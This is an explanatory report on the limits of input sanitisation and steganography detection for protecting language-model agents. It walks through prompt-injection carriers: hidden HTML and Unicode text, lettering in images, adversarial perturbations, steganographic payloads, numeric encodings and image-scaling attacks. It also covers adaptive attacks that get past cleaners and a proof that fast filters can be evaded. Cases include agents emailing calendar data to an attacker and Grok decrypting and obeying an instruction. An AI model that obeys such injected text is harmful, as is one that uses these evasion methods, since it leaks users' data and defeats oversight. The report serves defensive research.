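# Limits of input sanitisation and steganography detection for protecting language-model agents

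## What are input sanitisation and steganography detection meant to do for an agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user by opening web pages, reading email, running code and sending messages. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom write instructions meant for the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Input sanitisation and steganography detection are two defences against it. Sanitisation removes or alters parts of untrusted content before the model reads them. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. Steganography detection, or steganalysis, aims to determine whether an item contains such a message.

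Attackers already target AI agents through web content. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### One turn of an agent

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function the model has selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes the same cycle for agents that use a browser, in which the agent receives the state of a page and returns a browser action, which produces the next page.

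Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a guesthouse and email its prices to a friend. The agent's software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here the browser and a web address. The software runs the browser, adds the page to the prompt and calls the model again. The page holds the owner's description, guests' reviews and a photograph, so the prompt now contains material from strangers as well as the user's request. The model uses both to write its next tool call, an email with a recipient and a text. The software sends the email and adds the confirmation to the prompt for the next turn.

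Depending on its design, an agent may parse a web page's code, work from a screenshot, or do both. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, instructions planted as ordinary text work against all of these designs, while text inside an image threatens only agents that process the page visually.

A defence can act at three points in this turn. Before the page reaches the model, the software can delete part of it, rewrite it or block it. Training can make the model itself less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source; NIST lists training on hierarchies of trust as one such technique. After the model produces a tool call, the software can check it before running it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such check, called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send information from the conversation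 to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

Sanitisation and steganalysis are both applied before content reaches the model. A filter at that point needs no access to the model's internals, works with any vendor's model, and can stop hostile content before it has any effect. But it has to judge the content without knowing what the model would do with it. OpenAI compares sorting inputs into malicious and regular ones to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it.

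Because an agent works in a loop, tool results also enter the prompt, and content reaches the model on every turn. A file that first arrived as an image can return as text if a tool extracts something from it. A filter that inspects only web pages as they arrive will miss that text.

### Prompt injection, cleaning and detection

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by placing instructions in the conversation. The usual case for agents is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. In a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a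 CV telling the assistant to approve it, and the assistant may comply.

The same post explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats that field as a command. Language models allow no such guarantee, because they predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and that process does not separate instructions from data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead. NIST likewise says that current mitigations do not give full protection, and that designers may want to assume that injection is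 possible wherever a model receives untrusted input.

Within those limits, a filter can clean content or detect attacks. Cleaning changes the content, for example by deleting invisible text from a page or re-saving an image in another format. It can be applied to every input without deciding which ones are hostile, but it also damages harmless material. A cleaner that strips all hidden text, for instance, removes the descriptions that web authors write for screen readers. Detection leaves the content unchanged and classifies it as hostile or harmless, after which the software can block the item, warn the user or let it through. Detectors can miss attacks and flag harmless content. Many products combine cleaning and detection. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes content scanners that look for signs of injection in text and then strip or block whatever matches.

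Steganalysis only detects hidden content. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, a benchmark of hiding methods and detectors, treat it as a yes-or-no classification of each image. The defender sees the uploaded image but does not know the hiding method, the key or the message. A positive result means that the file probably contains something hidden, but does not identify it, and it could be an ordinary copyright watermark.

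### Four ways an image can carry an instruction

The simplest way to attack through an image is to write the instruction in it as readable text, for example in an advertisement, a post or a scanned document. A vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) then reads the instruction. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such models comply with harmful instructions written this way, and notes that the text classifiers used against prompt injection do not examine the pixels of an accompanying image. However, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models are good at optical character recognition (turning text in an image into characters) but may still treat what they read as data, not as an instruction, when the user has asked for something else.

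An attacker can also make the lettering too faint or too small for people to notice, but the model must still be able to read it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found that when text blends better into its background, people are less likely to notice it, but the model also reads and follows it less reliably.

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes, containing no lettering, that an attacker computes to push the model towards a chosen output. To a person, the result looks like the original picture, perhaps with a little noise. Computing the changes usually requires access to the internal parameters of the target model, or of a similar model if the attacker hopes the effect will carry over. Chen and colleagues report that targeted attacks on vision-language models do not carry over reliably.

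The last of these is the steganographic payload. Sun and colleagues describe the standard scheme, in which a sender embeds a message in an ordinary picture, the cover image. The resulting stego image looks the same, and a receiver extracts a copy of the message from it. In the best-known method, the bits of the message replace the last bit of the pixels' colour values. These values commonly run from 0 to 255, so each changes by at most one, and nobody sees the difference.

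Unlike the other three kinds of attack, this scheme needs a receiver to decode the message. Readable text, faint text and adversarial perturbations affect a vision-language model as soon as it processes the picture. A steganographic payload ordinarily does nothing at that point, because the model interprets the picture as a logo and does not collect its last bits in a prescribed order. Yocam and colleagues studied an email assistant that receives a signature containing a logo with an instruction hidden in it, and they state decoding as a precondition of the attack. An assistant that treats the logo as opaque data never extracts the instruction. Once a tool has decoded it, the instruction enters the agent's context as text and can pass from one agent to another as if it were normal working material.

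Several things could act as the decoder. The system that Yocam and colleagues built already included an extraction tool, so their results apply to agents that have one. They also mention a model prompted to look for hidden content. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which the language model itself recovered the hidden text, helped by error correction that the attackers had built into the message. An agent that can run code could in principle write its own decoder, but something would have to prompt it to do so. An attacker might do that with a second instruction. NIST describes this for encoded text, where the attacker encodes a command and then tells the model to decode it. The model has to be able to read that second instruction, so a text filter could detect it.

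Whether steganography detection is worth having depends largely on whether the agent can decode hidden data. Most steganographic payloads are just noise to an agent that can't decode them, so a detector protects it from little. However, Yocam and colleagues cite attack studies that reported some success feeding steganographic images directly to commercial vision-language models. An agent that runs extraction tools on incoming files has more use for a detector. No agent should rely on steganalysis to catch plain lettering in a picture, because the detectors learn the statistical traces that embedding leaves behind, and lettering leaves none.

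### "AI Agent Traps" as a statement of the problem

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an "agent trap" as any content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. It sorts traps by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the dynamics among many agents, and the human overseer. According to the paper, traps aimed at perception and action are fairly well understood, while those aimed at groups of agents or human overseers are largely theoretical.

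Steganographic payloads are one of four kinds of trap aimed at an agent's perception. Of the others, one hides commands in a page's code, another serves a different page to agents than to people, and the third uses the syntax of formatting languages such as Markdown as a disguise. All four rely on a gap between what a person sees on the screen and what the agent's software takes in.

The paper conflates two mechanisms in its discussion of steganography. It says that multimodal models process raw pixel values, so instructions concealed there are "parsed and acted on by the system". A few lines later it explains last-bit hiding and says that the agent can extract such data programmatically, which requires a decoder. The paper's examples include a noise-like image that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and perturbed pictures and sounds that steer a model's answers. Both are adversarial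 perturbations and contain no hidden message for a steganalysis detector to find, but a reader who accepted the paper's category might buy one to stop them.

Franklin and colleagues propose three layers of defence for a running agent. Source filters judge the credibility of external content before it enters the agent's context. Content scanners, which the paper likens to anti-malware software, search ingested material for hidden instructions or suspicious discrepancies. Output monitors flag anomalous shifts in the agent's behaviour and can suspend it. Sanitisation and steganalysis belong in or alongside the content-scanning layer.

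Each layer has a clear weakness. A source filter helps little when a reputable site carries text written by strangers. The TRAP benchmark used replicas of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because users can edit so much of what appears there, from reviews to calendar entries. Yocam and colleagues observe that antivirus programs match the signatures of known malware, whereas a picture with a hidden message is a valid picture with no signature to match, so the comparison of scanners with anti-malware software is imperfect. An output monitor acts only once the agent has started to go wrong. Franklin and colleagues offer their list of defences as a brief outline and leave the development of those defences to future work. They say the main difficulties are detection at web scale, tracing a bad output back to the trap that caused it, and attackers' continual adaptation, and they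 add that many kinds of trap have no standard benchmark.

### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. The rate depends heavily on how that goal is defined. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out a separate task chosen by the attacker, such as a tool call with the attacker's arguments, and not if it only gives the user a worse answer. One misspelt name can make such a call fail. Looser definitions give higher rates. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark called WASP in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though attackers fully reached their goal in far fewer.

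For detectors the false alarm rate matters as much as the share of attacks caught. It is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Many studies fold both kinds of error into an F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1. If TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of harmless inputs flagged, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1-score depends on the mix of inputs in the test, so a detector can score far better in testing than it would in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of stego images and flags 1% of clean ones. On a test set of 1,000 stego and 1,000 clean images, it catches 950 and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1-score of about 0.97. On a million images of which 100 are stego, the same detector catches 95 and flags about 10,000 clean ones. Its F1-score drops to roughly 0.02, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This is why Sun and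 colleagues list a low false alarm rate among the defender's aims, as well as detection.

All of these figures also depend on the attacker in the test. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack until something gets through. Attackers can be adaptive to different degrees. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit images and observe the agent's responses, but who revises the attack after each round. Sun and colleagues let their attacker choose the hiding method and prepare for common image processing, but explicitly exclude a fully adaptive attacker who knows the detector, its training data and its decision threshold. Their detection results are therefore best read as an upper bound on how well the same detectors would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

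NIST asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. Such testing is slow and difficult, and NIST notes that new defences often look very powerful but soon prove weak against new kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks of this kind to test published defences against prompt injection. These attacks matter because, as the title indicates, the defender has to commit to a filter first and the attacker can then work on getting past it.

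## What does cleaning text remove, and what gets through?

Cleaning works best on text that software can recognise by its form alone. Web pages contain comments that browsers never display, elements that the page's styling hides, and sometimes invisible characters. A program can delete all of these by rule, without interpreting them. A hostile sentence in plain view has no distinctive form, so the cleaning software has to judge its meaning, usually with another language model.

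### Hidden text that rules can strip

The guesthouse page might contain this line, in which [U+200B] stands for an invisible character:

```
Rooms from £80<!-- checked in May --> a night.<span style="display:none"> Old price: £70.</span> Break[U+200B]fast included.
```

A cleaner that deletes comments, hidden elements and invisible characters leaves this:

```
Rooms from £80 a night. Breakfast included.
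```

Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, includes a zero-width space (U+200B), which takes up no room on the screen. It also has invisible "tag" characters that correspond to the letters of the Latin alphabet, so a string that looks empty can hold a whole sentence. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) lists both kinds of character among the prompt-injection carriers that earlier studies had tested.

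Deleting every invisible character damages some legitimate text. A zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, so removing it splits a family emoji into separate people. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters. Persian uses zero-width non-joiners inside ordinary words, several Indian scripts need joiners to select the right letter form, and Khmer, which puts no spaces between words, uses the zero-width space to mark where a line may break. A developer can keep these characters where they have a known function and delete the rest, which leaves attackers much less room to hide data.

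A text extractor, the program that turns a page's code into plain text for the model, removes only some hidden instructions. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested one on a fake council page about bin collections that held six instructions for AI assistants, each planted in a different way. The extractor dropped the HTML comment and the image description, because neither is ordinary page text. It kept the hidden block, the white text on a white background and the one-pixel element, because extractors do not apply the styling that makes them invisible. To catch these three, a cleaner has to work out how the page would look on a screen. It would still miss the sixth instruction, which was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

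### Why ordinary sentences are harder

*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 study of AI agents that analyse compiled software, compares prompt cleaning with the cleaning of database input. A form field for a phone number should accept only digits and hyphens. Database commands need letters, so this rule blocks them all, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A field for guests' reviews has to accept sentences, so a similar rule can't block instructions to an agent, which are also written as sentences. Language models also have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases.

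Grammar does not separate instructions from data either. "Please quote prices with breakfast included" could be the owner's request to travel agents or an attempt to alter the email the AI agent is about to write. Recipes, manuals and booking terms are full of commands meant for people, and an attacker can avoid commands by writing a statement about what the rules require. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on whom it addresses and what the user asked for.

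Rules that filter sentences target known forms of attack. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a cleaner for tool outputs that doesn't call a model. It replaces forged conversation markers, passages that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. One of its rules matches the template that a benchmark puts around its injected text. Real attackers have no reason to use that template, so a good score on that benchmark would partly come from this rule. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that filters hold a finite set of patterns, while the possible injections are unlimited.

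Tool descriptions, which an agent reads to learn what each tool does, are easier to clean because they can be almost purely factual. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to remove commands, recommendations, prohibitions and words of obligation from them, while keeping the documentation of inputs and outputs. This could also remove an honest warning not to run a tool on live data. That loss may be tolerable in a tool description, but the same cleaning would remove essential content from a recipe or a page of travel advice.

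### Cleaning with a second language model

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unmodified general-purpose model to clean text. The software sends each tool result to this "guardrail" model, which checks it for an injected prompt. The model can look for typical attack wording and for text that does not fit the user's task. If it finds an injection, it copies out the passage. Models often get spacing and punctuation slightly wrong when copying, so the software searches the original tool result for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent receives the rest and can carry on with the user's task.

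The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging agents that pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 combinations. The agent ran on GPT-4.1. Shi and colleagues tried four standard attack wordings and counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four worked.

| Guardrail model | Clean results flagged | Injections missed | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
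|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 72.02% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.35% |

This test used GPT-4.1 both as an undefended agent and as the guardrail. More than half of the attacks succeeded against the agent, but the guardrail missed about one injection in 800. The model is evidently better at spotting an injection when asked to look for one than at ignoring one while doing another task.

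Small guardrail models did badly. The smallest that Shi and colleagues tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When they switched on its reasoning mode, it missed 76% of injections instead. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family performed almost as well as GPT-4.1. Cleaning text well this way therefore requires a fairly capable model to read every tool result, which adds cost and delay.

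PromptArmor also passed a test against an attacker that adapts. AgentVigil is a fuzzer, a program that generates many variants of an attack, keeps the most successful and varies them again. Shi and colleagues ran it against undefended agents and, separately, against agents protected by PromptArmor, and kept the five best attack templates from each run. The templates from the undefended run succeeded 70.48% of the time without a defence and never with PromptArmor. Those developed against PromptArmor succeeded against it 0.34% of the time.

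However, this attacker was weak. The templates it developed against PromptArmor worked only 36.99% of the time on undefended agents, about half the rate of the templates from the undefended run. PromptArmor also missed fewer of them, 2.26% compared with 4.86%. The fuzzer had not learned to evade PromptArmor, so the result is poor evidence about attackers with better search methods.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built a stronger attacker by training a language model to write injections through repeated trial against a defended system. They tested it on 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks, with the small open model Qwen3-4B producing the answers. Single attempts succeeded 92% of the time both with no defence and with PromptArmor. A second cleaner, DataFilter, cut the rate to 49%, but accuracy on harmless inputs fell from 74% to 63%.

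The change of attacker explains only part of the contrast with AgentDojo, because a fixed attack that combined several known tricks still succeeded 58% of the time against PromptArmor in these tests, down from 85% without it. The injections asked for content such as an advertisement, a phishing link or a false error message in the answer. Yin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer followed the injection's main intent, whereas an attacker on AgentDojo has to make the agent complete an action correctly. PromptArmor's near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo therefore do not carry over to every use of a language model.

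Newer models have also made older test cases less informative. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tried a selection of attacks from existing benchmarks on a recent model, and all of them failed, with or without a defence. On cases newly generated for the study, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 7.5% with PromptArmor, and the agent kept a task score of 90%. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with forty cases, so PromptArmor may have stopped only about four attacks that would otherwise have worked.

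### Deleting every instruction to an AI

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes every instruction addressed to an AI system, on the principle that data should not contain commands, so it does not have to tell malicious instructions from harmless ones. A small model marks each token in a tool result that belongs to such an instruction, and the software removes the marked tokens. Instructions to human readers, such as a request to post a form, stay in. The labelling model cannot follow instructions itself, which makes it hard for an attacker to disable it with an instruction.

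On AgentDojo, the better of two versions cut the attack success rate from 34.67% to 3.48% for GPT-4o and from 16.02% to 0.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no large loss in completed tasks. Das and colleagues also trained a comparable model to find only malicious injections. It reduced the rate for GPT-4o only to 21.92%, which suggests that much of the gain came from the broader target.

On questions about program code, the method lowered the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%, or to 33.0% with the other version. The cleaner removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

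Das and colleagues then invited experts to attack an email agent protected by the cleaner. The attackers had the source code and could see which passages the cleaner removed, but did not have the trained model's weights. Attack success fell from 34.37% to 2.82%, and only two approaches worked. One broke up words with punctuation so that the labelling model missed them, and retraining stopped those attacks. The other presented the instruction as a third party's compliance rule and succeeded in one of 360 submissions. Das and colleagues accept such rephrasing as a limit of any defence that looks for instructions.

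Other cleaners check external text against the user's request. SONAR, introduced in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), scores whether sentences in the request and the external text support or contradict one another. It then deletes external sentences that stray from the task, along with closely related neighbours. In its developers' tests, this cut attack success to nearly zero. *CausalArmor* (2026) has a language model rewrite a suspect tool result so that only facts relevant to the request remain.

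These methods keep relevant facts, and a false fact may be all the attacker needs. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that many defences fail when the attacker's task coincides with the user's. For example, if the user asks what a room costs and a stranger has written a false price on the page, the injection is disinformation and contains no instruction to delete. A test of relevance would favour the false price because it answers the question. SPILLWAY's rule about changed bank accounts covers one such case, but only because its developers anticipated it.

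### Content that an inspector cannot read

A text cleaner can only check what is readable at the stage where it runs. PDFs are a problem because their machine-readable text can differ from what appears on the page. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings, and hid more after being caught. A judge reading such a filing on screen sees nothing odd, but a summarising tool may also process the hidden text.

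Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and an optional challenge. One version had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth question. Both assistants solved this question and noted that it was missing from the printed page. They did not comply with hidden requests to identify themselves or sign the document. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The sixth question was an ordinary quadratic equation, worded like the others, so a text cleaner that checks wording would have had no basis for removing it. Comparing the text layer with the displayed page would have revealed it.

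Instructions can also be hidden in numbers. Sinha and Chavan built a system in which users submit files of decimal values for generating sounds or landscapes, and trusted software converts the values into a report for a language model. They hid text in the values that became readable only in the report, where it appeared in fragments. Text classifiers that inspected both the file and the report caught every attack written in plain English, but 94.3% of the attacks hidden in numbers succeeded across three commercial models.

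That figure comes from a lenient measure, which counted an attack as successful if the attacker's marker appeared anywhere in the output, even inside a refusal. On a stricter measure, the rates ranged from about 29% to 82%, depending on the attacker's goal. Sinha and Chavan also found that simple checks on the report's format or on the plausibility of its values stopped the version they tested. Their result concerns software that decodes such fields for a model, and they do not claim that production systems do this. The remedy, like the phone-number rule, is to check that a numeric field holds the kind of numbers it should.

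In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI disclosed in *Grok chat history leak* (2026) that xAI's assistant Grok could be led to decrypt an instruction with its own code-running tool and then act on it. Input filters could not read the encrypted text.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter weaker than the model it protects cannot always catch harmful prompts that the model can read. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a source of harmful prompts and a language model that acts on them such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

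The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter picks two large prime numbers p and q, publishes their product n and a random number r, and chooses a number of steps t. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n.

Anyone who does not know p and q has to square r, take the remainder on division by n, and repeat this t times. Cryptographers believe that extra processors do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The setter, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

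In the proof, an attacker derives a key from the puzzle's solution and uses it to encrypt a harmful instruction, producing bits that look random. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker supplies the encrypted bits instead, so the model writes a prompt that reads like a harmless one. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle in t steps, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. A filter that can't run that many steps can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

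The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is widely believed but unproven. It also assumes that the filter accepts most harmless prompts, runs much faster than the model, and has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would itself need aligning. Small classifiers and CommandSans meet the speed assumption, but PromptArmor does not when GPT-4.1 guards an agent that also runs on GPT-4.1. Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key.

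The model in the main proof is also artificial. It is designed to look for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that no fast filter can be safe for every possible model, but they have not shown that any existing model decodes such prompts. In response to the objection that their model is artificial, they cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, which exploited a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Agents that can run code are also closer to the proof's assumptions than a model on its own, because they can carry out long computations that the filter does not run.

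Another of their theorems covers cleaners, which are filters that alter a prompt instead of rejecting it. It draws on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text so that its origin can be proved later. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful instruction can survive a fast cleaner that makes only edits of that class. Ball and colleagues note that fully provable watermarks do not yet exist, so the strength of this result depends on which edits a watermark can withstand. A cleaner that rewrites a page from scratch may make edits beyond those, but the agent then works from another model's account of the page.

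## Why does cleaning text not reach the pixels of an image?

A text cleaner works on strings of characters. A vision-language model receives a photograph or screenshot as a grid of numbers, which the software normally doesn't convert into characters. If the guesthouse's photograph shows a noticeboard with an instruction on it, cleaners such as PromptArmor and CommandSans will not find the instruction, because they receive only text.

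### From file to vectors

The agent's software first decodes the image file into pixels. Each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Lettering in the picture is now just a pattern of lighter and darker values. The grids below show one colour channel of a letter T on a light wall, first in dark paint and then in a shade close to the wall's:

```
 40  40  40        198 198 198
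200  40 200        200 198 200
200  40 200        200 198 200
```

A search for the character "T" finds nothing in either grid. A person would see the T only in the first grid, but the second contains the same shape.

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how Llama 4, a vision-language model from Meta, processes an image and text. The software resizes the image, cuts it into tiles and rescales the pixel values to a standard range. A neural network called a vision encoder then divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Another step converts these vectors to the form that the language model uses for words. The software separately splits the user's text into tokens and looks up a vector for each. It builds a single sequence with markers where the image belongs, then replaces the markers with the image vectors. The model processes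 the whole sequence together from its first layer.

One common encoder splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels square. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each containing 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values. The model therefore receives 576 image vectors and perhaps a dozen text vectors for a short question.

A text filter on this prompt receives the question and, at most, the markers. It also can't reliably translate the image vectors back into words, because each token in the vocabulary has one fixed vector and an image vector may match none of them. In NVIDIA's example, a patch showing the word "STOP" on a sign produces a vector close to that of the text token "STOP", which lets the model read the sign. But no string containing the word exists before the model writes its output.

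*Walking the Embedding Space* shows how an attacker can use this gap against systems that answer a query by returning an image from a private collection. The attacker writes the hostile instruction into the query image and pairs it with a harmless text request. One run of 2,500 queries recovered up to 611 distinct radiology images. Moving the instruction from the text to the image barely reduced the attack's success.

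### How much room an image has

The number of values in a picture also gives an attacker a great deal of room. For a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels:

1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values

One hidden bit per value: 3,145,728 ÷ 8 = 393,216 bytes

A message of 500 characters at 8 bits each: 4,000 bits

4,000 ÷ 3,145,728 ≈ 0.13% of the values

About half of the chosen values already end in the right bit by chance, so hiding the message changes only about 2,000 of them.

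A cleaner can delete most invisible characters from text by rule, but no such rule can separate hidden data from the rest of an image, because every pixel value contributes to the picture on the screen. A filter also could not keep a list of hostile versions of a picture, because there are too many possible versions. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, an image with 3,145,728 values has up to 3^3,145,728 versions, a number with about 1.5 million digits, and a person could not tell them apart.

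Most of this space for hidden data is lost before the model processes the picture. Shrinking the image to 336 by 336 pixels leaves 338,688 values, about one for every nine in the original. A message in the last bits will not normally survive the resizing, but it remains in the original file, where a tool can extract it. An instruction aimed at the model has to survive the resizing or, in some attacks, depends on it.

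### What optical character recognition catches and misses

Text filters usually rely on optical character recognition (OCR) to inspect images. An OCR program finds areas that look like lettering, divides them into lines, matches the shapes to characters and outputs a string. The agent's software can then run the string through a keyword rule, a classifier or a guardrail model. If the filter finds an instruction, deleting it from the string leaves it in the image, so the software has to paint over that part of the image or block the whole file.

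Extracting an image's text with OCR and then filtering it can work for plain lettering, such as the line of program code on a T-shirt that NVIDIA used to show the traditional attack. Even then, the filter has all the weaknesses of text filters.

The OCR program and the vision-language model can also read the same picture differently. Many OCR programs work best on clean documents and discard characters recognised with low confidence. A vision-language model is trained on all kinds of pictures and can use context to guess a half-legible word, so it may read slanted, decorated or faint lettering that the OCR program drops. A developer can make the OCR program more sensitive, but it will then falsely detect letters in textures such as brickwork and leaves. Fainter text is also harder for the model to read, which limits how faint an attacker can make it.

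A picture can convey a command without containing any text. NVIDIA's security testers showed models images of a printer, a person waving and a globe in a row. The models interpreted these as "print hello world" and wrote the program. A cat next to a document produced the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file's contents, and a bin next to a document produced a command to delete a file. OCR finds no text in such pictures, so a keyword filter has nothing to match. An image-captioning program might report only a cat and a document, which sounds harmless.

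NVIDIA presents these as demonstrations and gives no success rates. They show that models can solve such puzzles, but an attacker would also need the model to act on the answer while doing something else for its user. Picture puzzles are also a poor way to spell out an email address or an account number, so they suit short, general commands better than detailed ones. NVIDIA concludes that input filtering alone is not enough, and recommends checking the model's output before it runs code or accesses files and requiring explicit confirmation for sensitive actions.

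Adversarial perturbations contain no letters or symbols. *Walking the Embedding Space* reports that Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered images and sound clips so that a model followed instructions encoded in them. Bailey and colleagues called such images "image hijacks". An OCR program run on one returns whatever text the original photograph contained.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that some quantity inside the encoder is a weighted sum of the n pixel values, with weights w₁ to wₙ. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by

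ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the weights are all about the same size, this total grows in proportion to n. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For the 338,688 values of a 336 by 336 image, the computed change is about 580 times as effective as noise. A real encoder behaves roughly like a simple weighted sum when the changes are small enough.

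### When the model receives a different picture

Even a perfect OCR program fails if it checks a different version of the image from the one the model receives. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once the product has shrunk them. The company tested the attack on real products.

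Shrinking an image replaces each group of pixels with a single pixel. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each group and discards the others. If the kept pixels are black and their neighbours are light, the full-size picture looks light with fine specks, but the small one is solid black. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can still control the result. The attacker needs a different picture for each method, and software libraries implement the methods differently, so Trail of Bits had to identify the method each product used before attacking it.

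The attack worked on six Google and third-party routes to a model:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, and the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user saw no preview of the smaller image that the model received and no request for approval. Vertex AI Studio did display the image, but only the full-size version.

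AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, reports that Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because users have to override the default safety settings for the attack to succeed. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier, a service that connects the assistant to other applications, which approves every tool call automatically. Both accounts can be true, because a connected service can have looser default settings than the assistant. Google's answer also addresses only data theft. Requiring approval for tool calls would not stop the hidden text from appearing in the smaller image or influencing the model's answer.

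Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. A preview helps someone who uploads one picture and looks at it, but it does little for an agent that opens hundreds of web pages unattended, and it would not expose an adversarial perturbation. For an unattended agent, the developer could run OCR on the resized image. This works only if no later step resizes the image again, and a developer who sends images to another company's model may not know what happens to them after upload. Trail of Bits regards limits on what injected text can trigger, including user confirmation before sensitive tool calls, as the strongest defence.

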